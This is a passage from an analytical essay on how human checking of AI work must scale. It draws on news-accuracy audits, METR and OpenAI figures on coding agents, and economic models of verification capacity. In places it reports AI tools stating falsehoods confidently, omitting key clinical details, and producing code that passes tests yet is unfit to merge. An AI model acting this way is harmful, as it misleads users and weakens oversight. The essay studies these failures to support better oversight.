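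Repeated audits of chatbots' answers about the news show no consistent trend. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asks leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. In August 2024, the chatbots repeated the false claim 18% of the time and gave no answer 31% of the time. A year later, they always answered, and repeated the false claim 35% of the time. Excluding the cases where they gave no answer, the rate rose from 26% to 35%. Some of NewsGuard's prompts imitate people who want to spread the claim, so ordinary users should see lower rates. In a February 2025 study, BBC journalists asked more ordinary questions and found significant problems in 51% of answers. A larger version run by 22 public broadcasters later that year found such problems in 45% of answers, but it covered more countries and languages, so it is hard to say whether the tools had improved.

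Better models may well have brought such rates down since. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, says that AI tools might be hallucinating less and that grounding answers in relevant documents has begun to make them more accurate. But it warns that the remaining errors come in polished, confident prose. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded an AI company, told Axios that developers optimise for things like speed, user satisfaction and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. Kalai makes a similar argument about benchmarks, but Klein's complaint covers the whole product.

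Counting false statements also misses important omissions. Axios describes a study at the Yale School of Medicine in which AI-generated drafts of clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom. Every sentence in such a note can be true, so a sentence-by-sentence audit would find no errors, but a doctor who relied on the note could still make the wrong decision.

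### Work that passes its tests

Automatic tests can check software, but code that passes them isn't always good enough to use. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the human-written tests on 38% of them. METR then reviewed the code as the projects' maintainers would and found none of it ready to add to the projects without changes. The problems included too few tests, bad formatting and poorly written code. METR estimated that fixing the code that had passed would take another 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

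Eighteen tasks and one early-2025 model are a small sample. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers review fixes written by newer models that had passed the tests of a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. METR allowed for the fact that maintainers also reject some human-written fixes that a project had accepted. It also cautioned that the result doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do, because they couldn't respond to reviewers' comments as a human developer would. But the result does mean that a passing test saves the reviewer less work than the benchmark score suggests, since she still has to read the code even if she doesn't have to check whether it runs.

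In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at reliability more broadly. They studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. They tested whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with reworded instructions and other small changes, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and how much harm its failures do. Across 14 models and two benchmarks, they found that large gains in capability over about a year and a half had brought only small gains in reliability. This agrees with the comparison of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and it bears more directly on checking, because if an agent's confidence were well calibrated, its user would at least know which results were most likely to be wrong.

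### OpenAI's records of its own research

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers wrote to test models, but OpenAI has published figures on the work its own staff give to coding agents. The first report, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on 6 September, and an update with the same main title followed on 18 November.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. The same report showed that the agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July, but that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention.

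OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks whose outcome was unknown or uncertain, and dropped points on its trend graph that had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These precautions are sensible, but they probably favour tasks with a clear result, which are also the easiest to check. If success is judged by whether a researcher accepted the work, then work containing errors the researcher missed would also count as a success.

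The November update, which used an updated method according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), reports success rates without human intervention. These rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is remarkable progress for seven months, but a researcher who delegates an afternoon's work is still more likely than not to have to step in or start again.

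Success also depends heavily on the type of work. The next table combines figures from OpenAI and iXBT.

| Type of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

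For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Differences this large help a researcher decide what to check most closely. She can expect to redo or repair most serving code, and can check answers to technical questions more lightly. But even at the best rate in the table, about one task in five fails, and the table doesn't show which tasks those will be.

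The differences also make the overall trend harder to interpret. If researchers gave agents equal amounts of monitoring and serving code, the agents would succeed 52% of the time at the rates in the table. If the researchers then shifted to 70% monitoring and 30% serving code, success would rise to 63% without any change in the agents. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not be due to better models alone.

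The volume of work has grown much faster than the success rate. By mid-October, according to iXBT, over two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than 10% were running at least 16. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) dates the start of this elevenfold rise to May. OpenAI's September report had measured the same rise across the whole organisation. Before June, its agents worked fewer total hours than its people, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour.

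The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) points out that running time is a poor guide to results, because it measures activity, not the quality of the output. It does give a sense of how much work there is to check. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that failed or needed help fell from 77% to 54%, but the number that did so still rises if researchers delegate more than 1.4 times as many tasks as before. Some of the elevenfold growth in running time surely comes from longer runs rather than more tasks, but nearly all of it would have to for the number of tasks that failed or needed help to have fallen.

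Spending has grown with use. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, they cost $23,000 a day in October. EconoTimes reports that part of the increase comes from more expensive models and changes in how they behave, so the amount of output to review may not have grown as much as spending.

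OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep them for three months. In a smaller poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Yet they also complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that needs close review before anyone builds on it at scale, and TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial correction. TechRadar also says that agents let researchers try out experimental tools in one day instead of several. Even an unreliable assistant can be very useful to someone who can discard most of her experiments, though less so to someone who must send out every result.

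The staff who know these systems best also doubt that the agents can take over the reviewing. According to iXBT, they consider AI weaker than people at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, and at choosing promising lines of research.

### Naam's case against the benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company figures to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. From charts the companies published, he estimates 80% success horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google DeepMind's chart, released with its Gemini 4 Argon model, covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the company's data to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

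He compares these with the 80% horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. The original *AI 2027* scenario comes out more than 100 times too high. Part of the gap arises because METR times outsiders to a project, who take longer than experts on it. But even if they took ten times as long, the most Naam allows for, benchmark horizons would still be three to four times too long.

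Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implies. The percentages OpenAI published allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The check fits METR's S-shaped curve to the two success rates for each month, treating the two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints).

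| Month | 50% horizon, estimated | 80% horizon, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% estimates are fragile because they extend the curve far below the task lengths that OpenAI's two bands cover. Still, the October estimate matches Naam's 16 minutes, although only his includes an upward adjustment, and the slow growth matches his finding too. At 50%, however, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's doubling times of 131 and 196 days. Naam is therefore right about the level of real-work horizons, and about their growth if 80% is the standard, but in the same data, agents at OpenAI improved at roughly the benchmark pace on tasks they complete about half the time.

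The length of tasks worth trying on an agent more than doubled in seven months, while the length of tasks it completes four times out of five barely increased. If that pattern is real, researchers would have good reason to delegate longer tasks, but nearly all of the additional work would be tasks that agents often fail at, leaving more failures for the people who check the work to catch.

This reading is uncertain because researchers may give agents harder tasks of the same length as the agents improve. Someone who delegated only routine three-hour jobs in March may also delegate awkward ones in October, and the success rate would then understate how much the agents had improved. It could also overstate the improvement if researchers have learned which jobs suit an agent and stopped delegating the others. Separating these effects requires giving successive models the same tasks. METR does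 this, but its tasks are tidier than real work.

OpenAI's measure of success is also stricter than it may look, because it counts only tasks completed without help. A human assistant given the same instructions might ask a question or need a correction halfway through, and that task would not count as a success. OpenAI doesn't report how often its human staff complete each other's requests without help, and the 46% success rate might look better beside that figure.

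Finally, the companies measured their own models. OpenAI chose which tasks to count, ran the classifier and estimated how long people would have taken, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the work is private. OpenAI sells coding agents and benefits from high success rates, so it is unlikely to have set out to make its figures look low. Naam, who relies heavily on those figures, complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. His comparison therefore covers two developers and leaves out Anthropic, whose models METR found to be improving about twice as fast as before.

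## Calculating how fast checking must grow

The amount of checking people will have to do depends on how much work they delegate, how long each check takes and how often the models are wrong. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are uncertain. The examples below use round numbers, which readers can replace with their own.

### Checking hours

The time a team spends on checking is

checking hours = number of tasks × task length × checking fraction × share checked

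Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task, as in METR's horizons. The checking fraction is the time one check takes divided by the task length. Suppose a team gives a model 100 one-hour tasks a month and spends 15 minutes checking each result. The checking fraction is then 25%, and checking takes 25 hours a month.

If task length doubles every four months and everything else stays the same, a typical task is eight hours long after a year, and the same policy takes 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job. If task length doubles every seven months instead, the policy takes about 82 hours a month.

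The extra hours may still be worthwhile, since the 200 hours of checking cover 800 hours' worth of work, the same ratio as before. But the team needs people who have those hours available and can judge an eight-hour piece of work. To stay at 25 hours a month, it could either check only one result in eight or keep spending 15 minutes on each result, which is now about 3% of the task's length.

The calculation assumes that the checking fraction is the same for long tasks as for short ones. There is little evidence on this, and the fraction could rise or fall as tasks get longer. If a program's tests already exist, running them may take no longer for a large change than for a small one. But in a long report, later sections build on earlier ones, so a checker also has to see whether the parts fit together. The 200 hours would fall to 71 if checking time grew only with the square root of task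 length, and would rise to 300 if a task eight times as long took twelve times as long to check.

### How long experts take to review a model's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, provides the best-known data on the checking fraction. The researchers collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. The tasks include producing spreadsheets, slide decks and legal or engineering documents. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the models' versions with human ones without being told which was which. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version, which gives a checking fraction of 27%.

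Experts estimated how long their own tasks take, and colleagues corrected the estimates, while software logged how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. The graders had to rank at least two versions and justify their choice, which may take longer than checking one. But a grader can prefer one spreadsheet to another without tracing every figure to its source, so a thorough check might take longer than the logged time. The paper also lists an average completion time of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would lower the checking fraction to 19%.

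Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate what a model saves. In their simplest scenario, an expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × expert's time

where *w* is how often graders prefer the model's version to the human one. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert works 1.12 times as fast as she would alone. If she keeps asking the model until it produces something good enough, she works 1.39 times as fast. A comparison of GPT-5's 4.5 minutes with the expert's 404 would have suggested a speed-up of 90 times.

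The formula also shows when a model isn't worth trying. Running the model and reviewing its result take 28% of the time the expert needs to do the task herself, so the model saves her time only if she can accept more than 28% of its results. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed her down. With o4-mini, at 29.1%, she would have roughly broken even.

As models improve, the expert redoes less work but still reviews all of it. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo (2026) points out that even if every GPT-5 draft were acceptable, the expert would spend 109 minutes reviewing each one, which limits the speed-up to about 3.6 times. Review accounts for 30% of the expected time with GPT-5 as tested and would account for 96% with a perfect model. Once drafts are that good, only faster or less frequent review can save the expert much more time.

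*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used the same 220 tasks to compare experts who worked alone with experts who used AI. The times with AI included writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Experts who used AI needed about 23% less time on average, with tasks weighted by each sector's share of the economy. In the GDPval formula, a saving that large corresponds to a model whose work the expert can accept about half the time. But the experts probably didn't work in the all-or-nothing way the formula assumes, and their times are totals, so they don't show how much of the work was checking.

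### Why delegated tasks grow more slowly than the frontier horizon

The 200-hour example assumes that the tasks people delegate grow as fast as the longest tasks the best models can do. Few users work that way. A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so users have good reason to delegate shorter tasks or step in partway. Much of the work people need done is also short, and it doesn't get longer when a better model comes out.

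Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports turn lengths for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from a user's instruction until the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and varied only between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the longest turns grew between October 2025 and January 2026, when the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell slightly as many new users arrived.

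These durations aren't directly comparable with METR's horizons, because Anthropic counts the time the agent runs, and a better model may finish the same work sooner. The trends are more informative, though they have the same weakness. In those three months, the longest runs grew at least as fast as METR's horizon, but the length of a typical run hardly changed. Anthropic calls the difference a "deployment overhang", because models could handle more autonomy than users give them.

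Two other measures of real work also grew more slowly than the horizon. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated what the work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions would have cost on a freelance marketplace. The value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, while a horizon that doubles every 131 days grows 2.6-fold in six months. Price is a rough stand-in for length, and Anthropic considers the estimates coarse, but only a very large error could explain that gap.

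Anthropic (2026) found that the estimated time a person would need to do Claude.ai chatbot tasks alone fell by an average of about two minutes between November 2025 and February 2026. PPC Land gives the February average as 184 minutes, so this was a drop of about 1%. The likely reason is a change in who used the chatbot and for what. Many newcomers asked about topics such as sports results, and some programming work moved to other Anthropic products. The average can fall even if tasks get longer for long-standing users, who tend to bring harder work. A team that has used models for two years is therefore better off looking at its own tasks, which may have grown much faster.

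The number of tasks can also grow faster than their length. At OpenAI, more and more researchers run several agents at once. Even short tasks can produce a lot to read. In Claude Code, an average turn produces about 2,400 words, and a typical session has about four turns. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute would take nearly 40 minutes per session.

### Undetected errors

Checking hours measure effort. The number of wrong results that people end up relying on is

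undetected errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share checked × detection rate)

The part in brackets is the share of errors that get past the checker. For the assistant's briefing, the formula gives 30 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.67 × 0.75), the same three undetected errors as before. The next table applies the formula to larger numbers, with a detection rate of 80% throughout.

| Outputs | Error rate | Outputs checked | Undetected errors |
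|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 8,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 360 |
| 8,000 | 5% | 8,000 | 80 |
| 8,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0 | 10 |

The first two rows show the case for worrying. The model has become twice as reliable, but the office produces eight times as much with it and can still do only 1,000 checks, so undetected errors rise from 20 to 360. To get back to 20 without more checking, the office would need a model with an error rate below 0.3%. Even checking everything would leave 80 errors, because checks detect only 80% of them.

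The last row illustrates the opposite view. If the office keeps its volume at 1,000 and the error rate falls to 1%, it can stop checking and still have half as many undetected errors as it had when it checked everything. Both outcomes depend on the number of outputs and how they are checked, as well as on how good the models are. If the office checks nothing, or keeps checking the same share of outputs at the same detection rate, undetected errors fall whenever the error rate drops by a larger factor than the number of outputs rises.

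In the second row, the office picks its 1,000 checks at random. Suppose instead that it can tell which outputs are risky, and the eighth it checks contains half of all the errors. It then catches 160 of the 400 errors instead of 40, with no extra work. The 240 that remain are still twelve times as many as in the first row.

The detection rate may also change when the model improves. If checkers check all 1,000 outputs and catch 80% of the errors, halving the error rate from 10% to 5% should cut undetected errors from 20 to 10. But if the checkers relax because they find so few errors, and their detection rate falls to 60%, 20 errors will still go undetected.

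These calculations also depend on what counts as an error. GPT-5 failed to win about 61% of its GDPval comparisons, but when Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine a sample of the losing outputs, the experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of their ratings were for work that was unfit for use or worse, and about 3% were for catastrophic mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5's error rate could therefore be around 60%, 18% or 2%, depending on the standard. An office using the formula has to choose one standard and apply it to the detection rate as well.

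### What happens when errors become rare

When most outputs are right, most checks find nothing. The average time it takes to find one error is the time per check divided by the product of the error rate and the detection rate. If checks take ten minutes and catch 80% of errors, finding one error takes an average of 125 minutes when 10% of outputs are wrong and 1,250 minutes, or nearly 21 hours, when 1% are wrong.

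A team may decide that such checking is no longer worth the trouble. To do so safely, it has to know that the error rate really is low, and the usual way to find out is to check a random sample. Suppose every output in the sample turns out to be correct. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Once that chance is below 5%, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower than *p*. Solving for *n* gives

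*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is why METR would need about 300 tasks to establish a 99% horizon. The next table assumes that each check takes ten minutes. Its figures for the time to find an error also assume a detection rate of 80%.

| Error rate | Time to find one error | Clean checks needed to show the rate is lower | Time for those checks |
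|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 hours | 29 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 21 hours | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 208 hours | 2,995 | 500 hours |

These sample sizes are minimums. They assume that the checker recognises every error. If the checker catches only 80% of errors, the team needs 373 checks instead of 299. They also assume that the checks find no errors, but even a model that is wrong only 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has just a 22% chance of getting through 299 checks without one. If the team finds one error, it needs 473 checks in total to make the same claim.

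The result also holds only for the model and the kind of work in the sample. If the team with 100 tasks a month switches to a new model every four months, it gets 400 results from each model. To show that the error rate is below 1%, it would have to check three quarters of them and find no errors. It could never show that the rate is below 0.1%, even by checking all 400. Small users will have to rely on evidence from others, such as a vendor's records or an industry-wide audit, and hope that their own tasks are similar.

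### When a check pays

Suppose a missed error costs someone five hours of work later. If 10% of outputs are wrong, skipping the check costs half an hour per output on average. Checking reduces that loss, but it takes time itself and misses some errors. The expected costs are

without a check: error rate × cost of a missed error

with a check: cost of the check + error rate × (1 − detection rate) × cost of a missed error

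Subtracting one from the other shows that the check pays when

error rate × detection rate × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

With an 80% detection rate, the left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 300 minutes, or 24 minutes, so a ten-minute check is worth doing. At an error rate of 1%, the left side is 2.4 minutes, and the same check takes more time than it saves. The break-even error rate is 4.2%. It falls to 0.2% if a missed error wastes 100 hours, for example because the wrong price ends up in a signed contract.

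The rule can also account for two smaller uses of time. Fixing a caught error takes time, so catching it saves only the loss it would have caused later minus the repair time. Rejecting correct outputs also creates work. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of them and each rejection wastes 20 minutes, this adds about a minute to the average check.

Longer tasks take longer to check. At a checking fraction of 25%, a one-hour task takes 15 minutes to check and an eight-hour task takes two hours. With an error rate of 10% and a detection rate of 80%, the shorter check is justified only if a missed error would set the user back more than about three hours, and the longer one only if it would set them back more than 25 hours. Mistakes in longer tasks often do more damage, but not always eight times as much.

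The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to use an AI tool at all. In an example from Lijo, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. It saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

In practice, people don't simply check or skip. They choose how long to look. Lijo models this with a formula from the theory of search, in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is

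1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each extra minute finds less than the one before. A sensible checker stops when the next minute costs more than it is likely to save, and this happens when the chance that an error remains has fallen to

*q*† = κ / (cost of a missed error − cost of repair)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, so *q*† is about 0.85%. If the model's error rate is 10%, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft. If it is 1%, she should spend less than one minute. In both cases about 0.85% of the drafts still contain an error when she stops, so the better model saves her about 11 minutes per draft but doesn't make her finished work more accurate. A better model improves accuracy only once its error rate is below 0.85%, when she should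 no longer check drafts at all. Until then, better sources or tests would do more for accuracy, because they make errors quicker to find and so lower the error rate at which she stops.

In this model, a checker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of her own time per draft, but wastes 33.5 minutes overall, counting the time someone spends dealing with the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about seven minutes. These two losses assume a true error rate above roughly 8.5%. A user who is unsure of a language model's reliability is therefore better off checking too much than too little.

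These results depend on the strong simplifying assumptions that each draft contains at most one error that matters, the checker knows the error rate, and she has no idea where the error is likely to be. When Lijo tried other search curves, the exact relation between error rate and checking time no longer held, although a checker who trusted the model too much was still never slower and never more accurate. Someone who can look up every figure in a short document can get below the 0.85%, because she can finish her search.

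### Required growth under different trends

The last table covers the earlier team with 100 one-hour tasks a month, where checking each task takes 25% of the task's length. The first three rows use METR's doubling times, which are in days and so differ slightly from the four and seven months used earlier. The real-work rows extend Anthropic's two trends to a full year and use the value of a Claude Code session as a stand-in for its length. The fourth column assumes that the number of tasks also triples.

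| Trend in task length | Task length after a year | Checking hours a month, 100 tasks | Checking hours a month, 300 tasks | Checking fraction that keeps 100 tasks at 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: doubles every 89 days | 17 hours | 430 | 1,290 | 1.5% |
| Middle: doubles every 131 days | 6.9 hours | 170 | 520 | 3.6% |
| Slow: doubles every 196 days | 3.6 hours | 91 | 270 | 6.9% |
| Claude Code: up 27% in six months | 1.6 hours | 40 | 120 | 16% |
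| Claude.ai: down 1% in three months | just under 1 hour | 24 | 72 | 26% |

In the fast row, the team would need two or three people checking full time, or more than seven if it also tripled the number of tasks. In the Claude.ai row, it would need no extra checking time unless it delegated more tasks. The real-work rows are probably closer to what most teams will face, at least for task length. The fast row is best read as an upper limit for a team that always delegates the longest tasks the newest model can handle.

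Checking hours depend most on how much work people delegate, meaning the number of tasks times their length. Task length alone changes the result 18-fold between the top and bottom rows, while the uncertainty in GDPval's checking fraction, between 19% and 27%, changes it by a factor of 1.4. Few organisations seem to record what they delegate to models, although they could predict their future workload better from a simple log of tasks and estimated lengths than from any of METR's doubling times.

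Which input affects the number of undetected errors most depends on how much the team can check. If the team checks every output, raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% halves the number of undetected errors. If it can check only 1,000 of 8,000 outputs, even perfect detection would reduce undetected errors only from 360 to 350, while halving the model's error rate would reduce them to 180.

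## Economic models of limited human checking

The office in the previous section could do only 1,000 checks, however much its model produced. Four economic models from 2026 are attempts to explain what sets such a limit and whether better AI would raise or lower it. Most of the numbers in them are illustrative rather than estimated from data, so the results show what follows from certain assumptions and aren't forecasts.

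### Two costs and four kinds of work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in the economy. The first is the cost of having an AI agent do the task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The second is the cost of having a person check the result:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes for a mistake to show. It is milliseconds for a compilation error and years for a venture capital investment. A long delay makes checking a heavy burden even if the checker reads for only an hour, because someone remains responsible for the result until the outcome is known. Experience reduces this burden, because an expert can often foresee how a piece of work will turn out.

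A firm automates a task if an agent costs less than a worker. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for checking. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

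Growing computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but no equally strong force moves them from right to left, because people have limited time and need years to build experience. A firm can afford a check only if the feedback delay is shorter than budget × experience / wage, so halving the checkers' experience would halve the longest delay the firm could afford.

Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The gap can understate the risk. Suppose the two shares are 60% and 50%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is 10 points, but the tasks that agents can do cheaply and people cannot afford to check make up 30% of the total. They acknowledge this difference and use the gap as a rough gauge.

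Firms have a reason to use agents in the runaway risk zone anyway. Suppose an agent saves a firm $100 on a task, but mistakes in unchecked work cost $150 on average, of which the firm pays a fifth and other people pay the rest. A $40 check would catch the mistakes. The firm skips the check because it gains $70 without it and only $60 with it. When everyone's losses are counted, the task produces a net loss of $50 without the check and a net gain of $60 with it. The firm would pay for the check only if it had to bear more than about 27% of the losses. Firms also have an incentive to let others start checking first, because one firm's checking produces tools and lessons that its competitors can use for free.

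The argument about incentives is fairly standard economics and needs no special assumptions about AI. The claim that the gap will widen has weaker support. In the core version of the model, computing power grows without limit while wages, budgets and feedback delays stay fixed, so the gap widens almost by assumption. Catalini and colleagues list ways to make checking cheaper, such as monitoring tools that reveal mistakes sooner and simulated practice that builds experience faster. But they don't estimate how much these would help, and without those estimates the model isn't enough to establish that the gap will keep growing.

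### More drafts for the same reviewers

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, looks at a shorter period, in which the number of people able to check is fixed. The paper distinguishes execution, which is producing a first version of something, from evaluation, which is checking it. When execution gets cheaper, people may produce more drafts than their reviewers have time for. The share of checking that gets done is then

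share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*)

where *m* is the share of checking that machines can do, *V* is the human time available, *κ* is the human time each draft needs, and *G* is the number of drafts. If reviewers have time to spare, the share is simply 100%.

In Gan's example, machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of drafts doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Under the paper's Proposition 2, the share falls whenever a more capable AI raises the number of drafts and reviewers are already at their limit. The first condition probably holds at OpenAI, where agents' running time per researcher rose elevenfold within months.

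Reviewers in this example do as much checking as before, but if the office started with 100 drafts, the unchecked part grows from the equivalent of 40 drafts to 120. The number of unchecked errors needn't triple too if the better AI is also wrong less often. Gan makes no claim about error rates, and the formula covers only how much checking people can do.

The result also assumes that *κ* and *m* stay constant. If the new drafts come with clear sources and take half as long to check, the share remains 60%. It also remains 60% if machines can do 47% of the checking instead of 20%. Where machines can do all the checking, as they nearly can for formal proofs, more drafts do not change the share.

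### Fewer juniors now, fewer checkers later

Over a longer period, the number of capable checkers can change too. Junior lawyers and programmers learn to recognise bad work partly by producing some and having a senior colleague correct it. If AI does the junior work, fewer people may learn to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In their core model, experience grows through hands-on work and simulated practice, and a fixed fraction *d* of it fades each period. It settles where the gains equal the losses:

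experience = (hands-on work + simulated practice) / *d*

If AI takes over half of the hands-on work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. Catalini puts this more briefly as "The ladder is breaking," quoted in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*.

The paper describes a second process, the "codifier's curse", which affects the experts who remain. When they correct an agent's work, their corrections become training data that helps the next agent work without these experts. An expert who refuses to provide corrections gains little, because a competitor with similar experience can sell the same ones.

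The doubled cost assumes fixed wages. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues instead assume that experts' pay rises faster than their experience. Under the same formula, a more experienced checker then costs more per check, so a loss of experience would make checking cheaper. Whether fewer juniors today mean more expensive checking later thus depends on how pay responds to the shortage, which the core model leaves out.

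Gan also models how long a cut in junior hiring takes to reduce the number of senior evaluators. Each year's seniors are those who stayed from the year before plus those who entered the profession some years ago and have now become senior. Suppose a profession permanently cuts junior hiring by a fifth in 2026, and juniors take ten years to become senior. The number of seniors doesn't change until about 2036. If 3.3% of seniors leave each year, the paper's illustrative figure, half of the eventual decline takes about another 21 years, so the profession would have 10% fewer seniors around 2057 than without the cut. Language models' time horizons have been doubling in months, so the missing junior loop is unlikely to be the main cause of a shortage of checkers this decade.

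Some evidence supports the first step. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), cited by Gan, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% relative to others after late 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell 9% in relative terms at firms that were hiring people to integrate generative AI, mostly because the firms hired more slowly. But Lambert and Schindler found that jobs exposed to AI also tend to be jobs people can do from home. When they accounted for both, the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

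Gan's own comparison of younger and older workers found no effect, though it would have missed people whom firms never hired. Employment had grown more slowly in execution-heavy occupations since 2012, and that trend did not change after 2022. None of these results measures whether people have become worse at checking. Gan calls the prediction about future evaluators untested, and it couldn't be tested with data that end in 2025.

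### Work that is new each time

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, starts from a common complaint among people who work with agents, that a task twice as large still takes them about twice the effort. The model treats a task as a series of *E* decisions. The person has to tell the agent what she wants, check its work, correct its mistakes and divide the task into manageable pieces. Some fraction *ν* of the decisions are new, meaning that the agent can't work out from what it already knows what she would want. Her total effort is

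*H* = (*ν* + *c*v + *c*c + *c*d) × *E*

where the three *c* terms are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing the work.

Liang's simulations illustrate this. The next table gives the expected effort for a task of 1,000 decisions, 300 of them new, where one unit is the effort of explaining one decision. The ordinary agent gets 30% of new decisions and 95% of routine ones right. The better agent gets 70% and 99% right and catches 80% of its own mistakes. The simulations leave out the effort of dividing the task.

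| | Ordinary agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what she wants | 300 | 300 |
| Checking | 50 | 20 |
| Correcting mistakes | 490 | 39 |
| Total | 840 | 359 |

The better agent saves more than half of her effort, but with either agent a task of 2,000 decisions takes twice as much effort as one of 1,000. Automatic checks, such as tests for a program, could eliminate most of the last 59 units. They would leave the 300 units, because a test can detect a wrong decision but not what she wanted instead. In this model, the verification burden can become very small, and most of the effort that still grows with the task goes into giving instructions.

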